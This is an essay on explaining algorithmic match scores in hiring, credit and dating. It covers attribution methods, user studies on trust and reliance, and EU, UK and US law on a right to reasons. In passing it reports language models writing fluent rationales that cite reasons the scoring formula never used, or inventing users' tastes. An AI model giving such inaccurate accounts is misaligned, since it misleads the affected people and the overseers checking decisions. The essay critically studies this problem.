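A read-back check compares the text with the attribution, so it can't detect problems with the attribution itself. In the earlier example, the applicants with a gap were exactly those who lacked leadership experience. A SHAP method that filled in missing inputs with values typical of people with the same known inputs gave each of the two factors −3.75 points. The sentence "Your lack of leadership experience took 3.75 points off your score" would pass every check on factor, direction and size, even though the formula doesn't use leadership.

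A plain-language account also inherits every other fault of the attribution it describes. If a provider hides the gap by comparing the applicant with someone who also has one, a text that reports the attribution accurately will omit the gap. If a programming error reverses all the directions, the text will repeat the error. Plain wording can even make matters worse, because it lacks the technical look that makes some readers cautious about a chart of SHAP values. To test the whole chain, an auditor has to run a changed-input test on the final sentence.

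### Can a language model report its own reasons?

When a language model does the scoring, a service may have no reliable list of contributions to put into words. Some researchers have therefore tried to train language models to describe their own calculations. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly assigned weights for the options' attributes. They then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute and compared the answers with the assigned weights. The models' reports were fairly accurate, and training the models to report such weights improved their accuracy. The improvement carried over to decisions for which the models hadn't been trained to use assigned weights.

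*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by Li, Guo and colleagues, used existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers for training. Among other things, the models learned to describe how particular words in the input affected their output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, they could answer some new questions of the same kinds, and a model generally explained itself better than a different model could explain it.

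Both results suggest that self-reports can contain information about a calculation and that training can improve them. But a model that learns from the output of an interpretability method may also learn that method's mistakes. The weights in the first experiment were also much simpler than whatever a language model does with a résumé, where the value of one skill may depend on many other facts. For now, a service could treat a self-report as a suggestion about what to test.

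### Fixed templates or free text?

Before language models became fluent, many recommenders filled in fixed sentences. A template for match scores might read:

"Compared with [comparison], [factor] [added / took off] [number] points."

The service could fill in a template for the applicant like this: "The gap in your work history lowered your score by 15 points compared with an outside applicant who has the same skills and job title but no gap." A program copies the factor, direction and number from the calculation, so it can't substitute a more plausible reason. The sentence is correct as long as the numbers and labels are. A person can also approve every possible phrase in advance, which is impossible with free text.

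Sani and colleagues acknowledge that templates stay close to a model's logic, but find them too inflexible and treat variety as a sign of quality. Between 91% and 99% of their system's sentences were unique. Variety makes sense for someone browsing hotels every week, but repetition is useful in a decision about a job, because two applicants who lost points for the same reason can see that they did, and an auditor can count how often each reason appears.

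Templates have trouble with facts that sound wrong. In the German credit data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, a credit history labelled "critical" counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described this or two similar cases correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time. A template would always get the direction right, but "Your critical credit history raised your score" would baffle most readers. Someone would have to write a clearer label or a short note explaining the category.

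Free text probably reads better than templates, especially when it has to combine several factors. But Martens and colleagues compared their stories with charts, not with short template sentences, so their results don't show how much readability a service would lose by using templates. The gain in accuracy is easier to estimate. Indeed reached 20 million messages a day. At that volume, a model with Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate of 1.4% would get a factor's direction wrong 280,000 times a day, even if every message mentioned only one factor.

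A service can also combine the two by printing the comparison, factor, direction and points from a template and using a language model only to write a friendlier introduction or answer follow-up questions. If the read-back check finds a claim in the free text that the numbers don't support, the service can send the template text on its own.

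## What do explanations do to the people who read them?

Researchers have studied whether readers like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the model, whether it leads them to follow the model's advice more often, and whether it improves their decisions. An explanation can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. For example, a recruiter might find the sentence about leadership clear and helpful, trust the score more because of it, and turn down a good applicant.

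### What job seekers and recruiters ask for

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, interviewed two job seekers, two recruiters and two people who hire for companies. Each looked at explanations of sample matches in three formats: a text written by ChatGPT, a bar chart of important features, and a graph that linked the candidate to the job through related jobs and people.

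The job seekers wanted a short text in simple language, with practical facts such as salary and travel distance at the top. They found the bar chart nearly useless because it gave weight to other candidates and vacancies that they had never heard of. They would have preferred a chart showing which of their own skills had mattered. The graph also made them wonder why the system had passed over other vacancies that seemed closer to the candidate.

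The recruiters preferred text too, and wanted possible deal-breakers first. One of them liked longer texts because they gave her more to talk about. Part of a recruiter's job is to persuade a candidate and a company to accept a match, and the recruiters could use some paragraphs for this almost word for word. They would still have checked the match against the résumé and the vacancy. The company representatives preferred a simplified graph, and thought a better bar chart could help them check that the model had ignored irrelevant details.

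Six people are too few to show how common these wishes are, but the interviews do reveal a conflict. Recruiters want arguments for a match, and good arguments may have little to do with how the score was calculated. A recruiter trying to place the applicant from the toy case has no use for a sentence about the 15 points she lost, but the applicant does. Job seekers who ask to see salary and travel distance first are asking about the job, and those factors may not have affected the score either.

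Schellingerhout and colleagues also cite work on online dating by Kleinerman and others, who found that when approaching someone has a significant downside, explanations work better if they cover what both sides want. In that case, "they are looking for someone with your skills" matters as much as "this company has what you want".

### Readers also like explanations that contain no true reasons

People generally like fluent explanations. The review *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which Lubos and colleagues showed 97 people explanations written by a language model alongside simpler ones. Participants clearly preferred the language model's explanations and said the detail and background knowledge increased their trust.

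Fluent explanations can also make people want what a system recommends. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) reports an experiment with 759 people that compared film recommendations with no explanation, a general one, or one that linked the film to others the person had seen. People rated the linked explanations as meeting their needs better, and these explanations made them more willing to watch the film. The experiment did not record whether they watched it. The language model that wrote the linked explanations was instructed to highlight how the film appealed to the person's viewing history, according to the 2025 version of the paper. Such a text is partly an advertisement, so the result, like Indeed's rise in applications, is better evidence of persuasion than of understanding.

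True reasons can instead lower trust. The same version cites a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues of 341 users of a fitness-plan recommender. Users trusted its recommendations less when the explanations revealed that it had used their friends' activity on social media. A service that judged its explanations by trust alone would have a reason to leave such facts out.

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, went further and tested explanations that could not contain a true reason. Their film recommender follows links in a database, for example from a user to a film she has watched, then to its genre, then to another film in that genre. A language model wrote several versions of an explanation for each recommendation. For one version, it received the path the recommender had followed. For another, it received only the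 recommended film, a note that the reader was a layperson, and the goal of making the system more transparent. With no information about the user in that case, it tended to invent films she had watched or genres she liked.

The 216 participants each read eight explanations from a single version and rated them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness. The average rating was highest for the version without any true information (3.63) and lowest for the version built from the real path (3.12). Three versions that used the viewing history but not the path fell in between. Participants also rated explanations as more transparent when the prompt had asked for transparency, even though none of those prompts described how the recommender worked.

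This doesn't prove that people prefer false reasons to true ones. The explanations built from the real path averaged only about 28 words, and longer texts generally got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46). Participants saw no long explanation based on the path, so they may have liked the detail. They also judged recommendations meant for somebody else, which made invented tastes hard to spot.

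An applicant would notice if a message praised a degree she doesn't have, but knowing her own background wouldn't help her spot a false claim about the formula. She knows whether she has led a team, but not whether leadership affected her score.

### Real and shuffled reasons in job matching

An experimenter can test whether the reasons themselves help anyone by comparing real explanations with false ones that look the same. *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) did this with 30 people, ten each in the roles of job seeker, recruiter and company representative. Participants chose the best of five recommended candidates or vacancies twice, once with real explanations and once with random ones, and the order of the two conditions was randomized.

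The real explanations used the model's attention weights. The random ones used random weights instead, so they showed the same facts with different importance. A choice counted as more correct if past records from a Chinese recruitment site showed more interest between that candidate and vacancy. The table gives the averages for all 30 people.

| Measure | Real explanations | Random explanations |
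|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0 to 3) | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| Time to decide | 330 seconds | 366 seconds |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.43 | 7.12 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 7.02 | 6.65 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 6.36 |

Real explanations got slightly better ratings but led to slightly worse choices, though none of the differences was statistically significant in any of the three groups. Treating the two rounds as separate samples gives a rough 95% interval of −0.7 to +0.1 for the difference in correctness, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit or a considerable harm.

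Participants' comments as they worked are more informative. Many used the text to look up facts about a candidate, then weighed those facts themselves. The candidate chosen most often by recruiters and company representatives had work experience similar to the vacancy. That experience had the largest weight in the real explanation and a below-average weight in the random one, but participants read their own reasons into the explanation and described it as the model's main argument in both. The two texts often differed only in a phrase, such as "somewhat important" in place of "very important", and most people missed the difference.

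The design made it hard to detect a difference between the "real" and random explanations. Participants saw the same five options in both rounds, and only seven people changed their choice. The random version also kept all the true facts about the candidates, so it was still informative. More fundamentally, the "real" explanations may not have been faithful. Attention weights alone don't explain a score, and they can't be negative, so a strong argument against a candidate could appear as a large bar. Some participants found these weights puzzling because they assumed that every argument favoured the candidate.

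The study therefore shows that readers can overlook a large change in the stated importance of reasons, but not that they would overlook "the gap took 15 points off", which gives a direction and a size.

### Following the model more often

A match score can influence people even without an explanation. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid disclosed that it had told some poorly matched pairs that they were excellent matches, and that the false percentages had encouraged them to talk to each other. The experiment changed only the score, so any study of explanations has to separate their effect from the score's.

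Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 participants to judge whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Each participant made 20 judgements, with a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction to refer to. A quarter saw no explanation of the prediction, and the others saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

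The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). Neutral explanations increased this most clearly. Extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

More reliance need not be harmful. In a choice between two answers,

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Here p is the share of predictions that are right, r is how often people follow the right ones, and w is how often they follow the wrong ones. Suppose p is 0.7, close to GPT-4o's accuracy in the experiment. If r and w both rise by 5 percentage points, people's accuracy rises by 2 points, because most of the extra agreement is with correct predictions. But if r rises by 3 points and w by 7, people follow the model more often and their accuracy stays the same, because the gain and the loss cancel out (0.7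 × 3 = 0.3 × 7).

Marusich and colleagues found signs of the second pattern. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling which predictions to reject. Because the analysis was unplanned, this part of the result needs repeating.

After each answer, the participants also learned whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to notice that a good explanation could accompany a wrong prediction. Recruiters have less chance to notice this because they rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

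### Good ideas that screeners rejected

In the experiment closest to screening job applicants, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. Their 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals for new health equity projects and made 3,002 decisions. The three conditions were no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject a proposal, and the same recommendation with a written rationale.

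Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, according to the newest version of the paper, recommendations without rationales improved the quality of decisions. Adding rationales made evaluators more likely to comply but did not improve their decisions. Evaluators who saw rationales followed recommendations to reject especially often, so they turned down more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. According to the paper, the rationales discouraged "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against the model, because evaluators accepted persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

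Earlier versions of the paper gave a different account. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane and colleagues reported that evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. On subjective criteria, they followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale, but on objective criteria the difference was not significant. Mouse-click records also showed that evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to reject on objective grounds overrode it more often, particularly when it came with a rationale. The researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny.

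By the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the emphasis had moved to the risks. Its abstract states that both groups with AI help did better than unaided evaluators, whereas the newest version reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. Both versions report that rationales increased compliance without improving on a bare recommendation, and that finding deserves the most weight. It is less certain whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI, because the two versions give different answers for the same experiment.

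The measure of quality is also debatable. An expert panel's opinion of an early proposal is a reasonable standard, but it can't show which projects would have succeeded.

A small piece of evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from hospitals. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked the eyes of people deciding whether to accept an AI system's rota suggestions. When an explanation was shown, people looked more at it and less at the shift plan, which they needed to judge the suggestion. They welcomed the explanations, but accepted no more suggestions and felt no more confident than without them. The explanations seem to have replaced some checking without changing the decisions.

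Lane's and Marusich's experiments both used rationales of the kind that match services now print, so neither can show what a faithful account would have done. Lane and colleagues say that GPT-4's rationales did not reveal the model's internal workings. But Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which found that explanations drawn from the model itself, based on features or rules, often don't improve decisions more than a prediction alone does. Faithfulness may be necessary for an explanation to help, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

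### Choosing not to know

Readers may also avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Chan had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, using an AI system's predictions of default. Some participants received a fixed bonus, while others were paid only if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same incentive as the lender.

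Participants whose pay depended on borrowers repaying their loans were more eager to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations. *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, reports that avoidance rose by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies a rise from about 45% to 54%. The effect faded when the explanations were described as purely financial or when they hid the borrowers' demographics. Participants apparently wanted to avoid learning that the profitable choice was also discriminatory.

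When an explanation revealed that the system had penalised a borrower for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made more money. This is some of the best evidence here that an explanation can make people resist a model. It also shows a weakness of letting people choose whether to see an explanation, since those with the most to gain from the model's recommendations were the least willing to look at the reasons for them.

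A recruiter whose pay depends on filling vacancies might behave the same way, although nobody tested this. LinkedIn's members rarely click to see the reasons for a fit level, perhaps because they are in a hurry or not interested. A reason behind a button does little to protect an applicant if the recruiter never clicks it.

### When explanations help

*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) collected many user studies that compared explanations with none, and found that most reported benefits. The results for persuasion were mixed, and many of the studies tested different types of explanation, so the review supports particular designs more than explanations in general. In one robotics study it covers, explanations made people more effective only when the robot's ability was low. This makes sense, because people can add little when a system is nearly always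 right.

The best-supported effect of explanations is on readers' understanding. The written stories that Martens and colleagues tested conveyed a model's reasons far better than SHAP charts did. That may have been worthwhile in itself, but Marusich and colleagues point out that the stories did not change how often people agreed with the model's decisions.

In some experiments, explanations improved people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite one by Leichtmann and others, held at a public art festival, in which explanations improved people's choices about which mushrooms to pick. Schellingerhout and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and others, which found that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI. In a second experiment by Chan, explanations improved accuracy when they complemented information participants already had. But participants were willing to pay too little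 for the explanations, apparently because they didn't anticipate how an explanation would combine with what they knew.

These results suggest that an explanation is most useful when the reader can compare it with something else. Someone picking mushrooms can compare it with the mushroom, and a loan officer with private information can ask whether the model has taken that information into account. GPT-4's rationales about a proposal's originality or promise gave evaluators much less to check, and the rationales increased compliance most on subjective criteria. This is an interpretation of several very different experiments, and a direct test could prove it wrong.

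It does fit what people in job matching asked for. In the experiment with random explanations, participants wanted direct references to the documents, such as a statement that the vacancy requires two years of experience and that the candidate has them. Anyone can check this against the résumé. In a statement like "the gap between January 2023 and February 2024 took 15 points off", at least the dates would also be easy to check.

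Another approach is to present evidence for and against each option without recommending one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which this approach improved decisions without taking more time, and in which participants engaged with the evidence. The paper's own results were less favourable, but it still considers the approach worth pursuing. Schellingerhout and colleagues recommend something similar for hiring, with the benefits and drawbacks of each match listed side by side.

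### Who read the explanations?

Most of these experiments tested people who make decisions about others. The table covers the main ones.

| Study | Who read the explanations | Whose prospects were at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Schellingerhout and colleagues, interviews | 2 job seekers, 2 recruiters, 2 company representatives | Nobody's, since the matches were samples |
| Schellingerhout and colleagues, experiment | 10 people in each of the same three roles | Nobody's, since the candidates were fictitious |
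| Lane and colleagues | 228 evaluators | The people who had submitted proposals |
| Marusich and colleagues | 320 online participants | Nobody's, since the cases came from old datasets |
| Chan | Participants acting as loan officers | Real borrowers |
| Feng and colleagues | 759 film viewers | Their own, for one evening |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | 216 online participants | Nobody's, since they judged films recommended to others |

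None of the seven studies gave an explanation to anyone harmed by a real score. Two included people in the position of a job seeker, 12 in total, but none was reading about a decision on their own application. The ten in the experiment played an invented candidate, and some struggled to decide on behalf of someone whose field they didn't know. Feng and colleagues' participants did read about themselves, but a poor film recommendation does little harm. In the Yelp experiment by Leng, Liu and Ruiz, people answered for their closest friend.

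Surveys of customers come somewhat closer. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) asked people which explanations they preferred for targeted advertisements and loan decisions, and found that counterfactual explanations were generally not popular, despite their popularity with researchers. Applicants may not welcome them either. But survey respondents have no mistake to correct, and an unpopular explanation can still be the one that helps an applicant get a mistake corrected.

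Results from studies of decision-makers may not hold for affected people, who could be better or worse at judging an explanation. A rejected applicant has more reason than a recruiter to read carefully, and she knows her own history, so she may be better at spotting a wrong date or a missing qualification. But she usually sees only one score, has no other cases to compare it with, and never learns whether the model was right. She may also be more easily misled about what to do next. If the service tells her that she lacks leadership experience, she might spend months acquiring it, a harm that no experiment with recruiters could detect.

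None of the studies described here measured whether explanations helped people find errors in their own files or win an appeal. Researchers could test error-finding without affecting anyone's career by giving volunteers a rejection based on their own résumé, with one fact deliberately misread. One group would receive no reason, another a fluent rationale, and a third a counterfactual computed from the model. The researchers would then count how many people in each group found the error and how many accepted a false reason for the result.

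## What must an affected person be told by law?

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation so that they can contest a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone (Article 22) and lets people who face one ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15). Lawyers long disagreed about how much this phrase requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

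### A very good rating and a refusal

An Austrian phone operator refused to sign or renew a contract with a customer, whom the Court calls CK, because an automated assessment had rated her credit too poor. The assessment came from the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic behind it. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy protected anything it hadn't already told CK.

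D&B had told CK her score and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B gave her no more information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided D&B had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

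This time, the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that D&B had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

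The Vienna court had a particular reason to want D&B's account checked. The information D&B gave CK, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. D&B had apparently explained a different result from the one used to refuse her the contract.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a specific result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The Court reasoned that Article 22 lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and that they can't fully exercise those rights without understanding the reasons for the decision.

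To meet this duty, a company must describe the procedure well enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how the company used them. The press release isn't binding, but it's hard to see how anyone could explain a procedure without covering that. Just handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex to explain.

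For credit profiles, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the Court wrote only that a national court "could" accept them as sufficient in a case like this one.

The Court also held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The authority or court might still decide that CK can't see D&B's formula.

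The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice gave a more limited answer. CK can check her personal data under the general right of access, and she can also ask for any profile that the operator acted on but D&B never showed her. If that profile's result differs from the one D&B gave her, D&B must explain the difference. The Court didn't adopt the expert's list. Under its ruling, any disputed data about other customers would go to the authority or court first.

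### Would a fluent rationale be enough?

The case wasn't about text written by a language model, so applying it to such text is an inference. But the phrase "actually applied" strongly suggests that an explanation must be faithful. If a language model writes a rationale without information about how the scoring model reached its result, the text doesn't explain the procedure the company applied, even if it's clear, polite and right by chance about one of the causes.

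If the GDPR right covers the applicant who came fourth, the sentence about leadership should not satisfy it. Nothing in the judgment suggests that trade secrecy could justify telling her something false, though it might justify telling her less.

A better answer would be: "We scored you on your skills, job title and work history. Without the gap in your work history, you would have scored 80 instead of 65 and made the shortlist." It identifies the data used and the effect of a change, without mathematics. If she also asked for her rivals' scores, the service could object that these were other people's data, and an authority or court would have to decide.

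The judgment leaves open how exact an explanation must be. A service could defend either 12 or 15 points as the effect of the gap if it stated which comparison it used. An approximation that gets the direction of an effect wrong is harder to defend, because the applicant would contest the wrong thing.

A model's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining how the model used someone's data. A company that can't find this out probably can't comply just by writing more clearly. It would have to test the model, replace it, or stop letting it make the decision.

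### Which matches count as automated decisions?

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and that has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that sells scores can itself be making such a decision in some circumstances, even if its customers decide what to do with the scores.

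A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or their weights, and said that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

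Otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have given one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Many employers that buy matching software are in the same position as the bank.

The GDPR's introductory text gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a decision it covers. The toy service probably qualifies, because it shortlists the three highest scorers and nobody looks at the applicant in fourth place. Her rejection was automatic, even though a recruiter may choose carefully among the top three. A recruiter who reads every file and often disagrees with the scores would probably take the case outside Article 22. Many real cases fall in between, as when a recruiter can see every applicant but rarely scrolls past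 the first page. The Court didn't set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong.

It may also be unclear whom the applicant should ask. SCHUFA ran its own database and was responsible for its own scores. But if a software company only processes applications on an employer's instructions, the duty to explain would normally fall on the employer, who would have to get the information from the software company.

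It is harder to tell whether the rule covers job recommendations. Indeed suggests vacancies in its messages without turning anyone down, so a single poor suggestion probably has no significant effect. A site that never showed better-paid jobs to a qualified person could harm her much more, but she would have trouble finding out.

Most dating matches probably don't count as decisions with significant effects either, since two people still choose whether to meet, and one missed suggestion is a small loss. A member would have a stronger case if an automated system shut them out completely. For mentoring, the answer depends largely on what comes with the match. A score that determined who received one of ten funded places on a university programme could count, but one that suggested a lunch partner wouldn't.

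People whom Article 22 doesn't cover still have the general right of access to their personal data. Since the Court treated CK's credit profile as something she could ask for, a job seeker or dating-site member can probably ask for the scores a company has calculated about them. But a dating score also concerns the other person, so the company may have grounds to withhold some of it.

Explaining a decision covered by Article 22 isn't always enough to make it lawful. In SCHUFA, the Court described the article as a prohibition in principle. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer that automatically rejected applicants would need one of these grounds even if it explained every rejection perfectly.

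### The AI Act and the rules in Britain

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to some decisions that Article 22 doesn't cover. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, such as one that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. If the decision significantly affects someone and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She has this right even if a recruiter was involved, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

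An explanation of the "main elements of the decision" may cover less than an explanation of the procedure actually applied. An employer could tell an applicant that her score of 65 kept her off the shortlist and that nobody reviewed her file, without mentioning the gap that lowered her score. To call that explanation "meaningful", the employer would have to argue that she didn't need to know about the gap.

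The Omnibus of 2026, a package of amendments to the AI Act, moved the duties for high-risk employment systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so an applicant can't safely count on it before then.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make automatic rejections easier to justify, but people would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

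Britain has already gone further by replacing its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions and keeps tight restrictions mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A company must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account, but it doesn't bind them.

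### Specific reasons in American credit law

No general federal law in the United States gives rejected job applicants a right to reasons, but rejected borrowers have had that right since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

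The official commentary on Regulation B covers questions much like the technical ones about faithful explanations. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate to factors that the system actually scored. The commentary suggests that lenders find the principal reasons by identifying the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below a baseline. The lender can use either the average of applicants who just passed or the average of all applicants as the baseline.

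In the toy case, both comparisons identify the gap in the applicant's work history, so a lender using this formula couldn't cite leadership under either one.

Even in credit, the duty doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that disfavours long employment. "Length of employment" could be an adequate reason in the notice, but most readers would assume that they hadn't been in their job long enough and wrongly conclude that staying longer would help.

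### Is a match score a consumer report?

On January 20, 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the recruiting-software company Eightfold in California, seeking to apply another old credit law to match scores. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, they claim that Eightfold gathered data about applicants from sources such as social media, gave them "Match Scores" from zero to five, and filtered out those with low scores before anyone read their applications. Kistler told the New York Times that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues."

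The lawsuit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and doesn't allege that the scores were biased. The Act covers reports about people that companies compile for employers as well as lenders. If the scores are "consumer reports", Eightfold and its customers would have needed to tell applicants about them, get their permission and let them dispute errors. The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could be large for a company with data on more than a billion workers.

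Eightfold denies the claims. In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs quotes Eightfold's spokesperson as saying that "we do not scrape social media and the like", and that the company uses only information from candidates and employers. If this is true, the applicants' case is harder but not hopeless, because they also object to the personal characteristics that Eightfold allegedly inferred from the data.

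The legal question is also uncertain. The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) notes that Eightfold may not count as a reporting agency if it doesn't assemble information to supply reports to others. An exemption for first-hand dealings between a person and the company making the report may also apply. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that treated algorithmic hiring scores as likely consumer reports. The National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) describes this guidance as possible support for the applicants' position, but Jacobs reports that the Trump administration later rescinded it.

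Even if the case against Eightfold succeeded completely, applicants might not learn the reasons for their scores. They would be able to see the report and correct errors, such as wrong dates for a job, but this would help much less if all the facts were right and the model had penalised an employment gap.

People can also challenge a score by suing for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday. According to Mondaq, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be treated as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools, and in May 2025 the case received preliminary certification as a nationwide collective action for applicants over 40. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* reported that Workday must face claims over its screening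 software.

Such cases can let a court examine how a model works, but applicants first need a reason to suspect discrimination. The rationales they receive may not give them one, as Karvonen and Marks found with language models that screened applicants.

### Colorado's new notices

Colorado has come closest to giving American job applicants a right to reasons like the one borrowers have. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's earlier AI law and covers decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's AI company x.AI could delay the new law.

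The law applies when an automated output "materially influences" an important decision about a person. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. This is broader than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, because the law still applies when a recruiter makes the final choice.

Among other areas, the law covers education and jobs that may create an employer-employee relationship. It doesn't seem to cover dating or the kind of freelance work Malt arranges. It would cover a mentoring match only if the match counted as an "education opportunity" or affected access to a job. The law also excludes advertising, search and product recommendations, so messages like Indeed's may not be covered even though they concern jobs.

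An organisation that turns someone down with the help of such a system has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. She can ask how to correct false information about her, and can have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The organisation doesn't have to correct scores or predictions. If it had wrongly recorded a gap in the applicant's work history, she could have the dates corrected, but she couldn't use this right to change her score of 65 and would have to ask for human review instead.

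The law doesn't expressly require the organisation to give its reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, would require it to. Under the draft, a notice must describe the principal reasons for the outcome "with specificity". The organisation can meet this standard by citing an applicant's credit score and length of employment, but not by citing internal standards or policies. If the organisation relied on a score, it must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If it inferred something from her data, such as her social class from her address and past jobs, it must tell her that too.

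The draft also requires accurate notices and forbids false or misleading ones. The sentence about leadership should therefore fail in Colorado as well as in the EU. But a notice that reads "You received a match score of 65 out of 100, based on your skills, job titles and work history" would closely follow one of the draft's own examples, in which a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because of a risk score of 82 based on rental history and credit score. The applicant would learn her score and the data behind it, but not that the gap alone had lowered the score. Regulation B wouldn't let a lender simply cite a low score from its own system.

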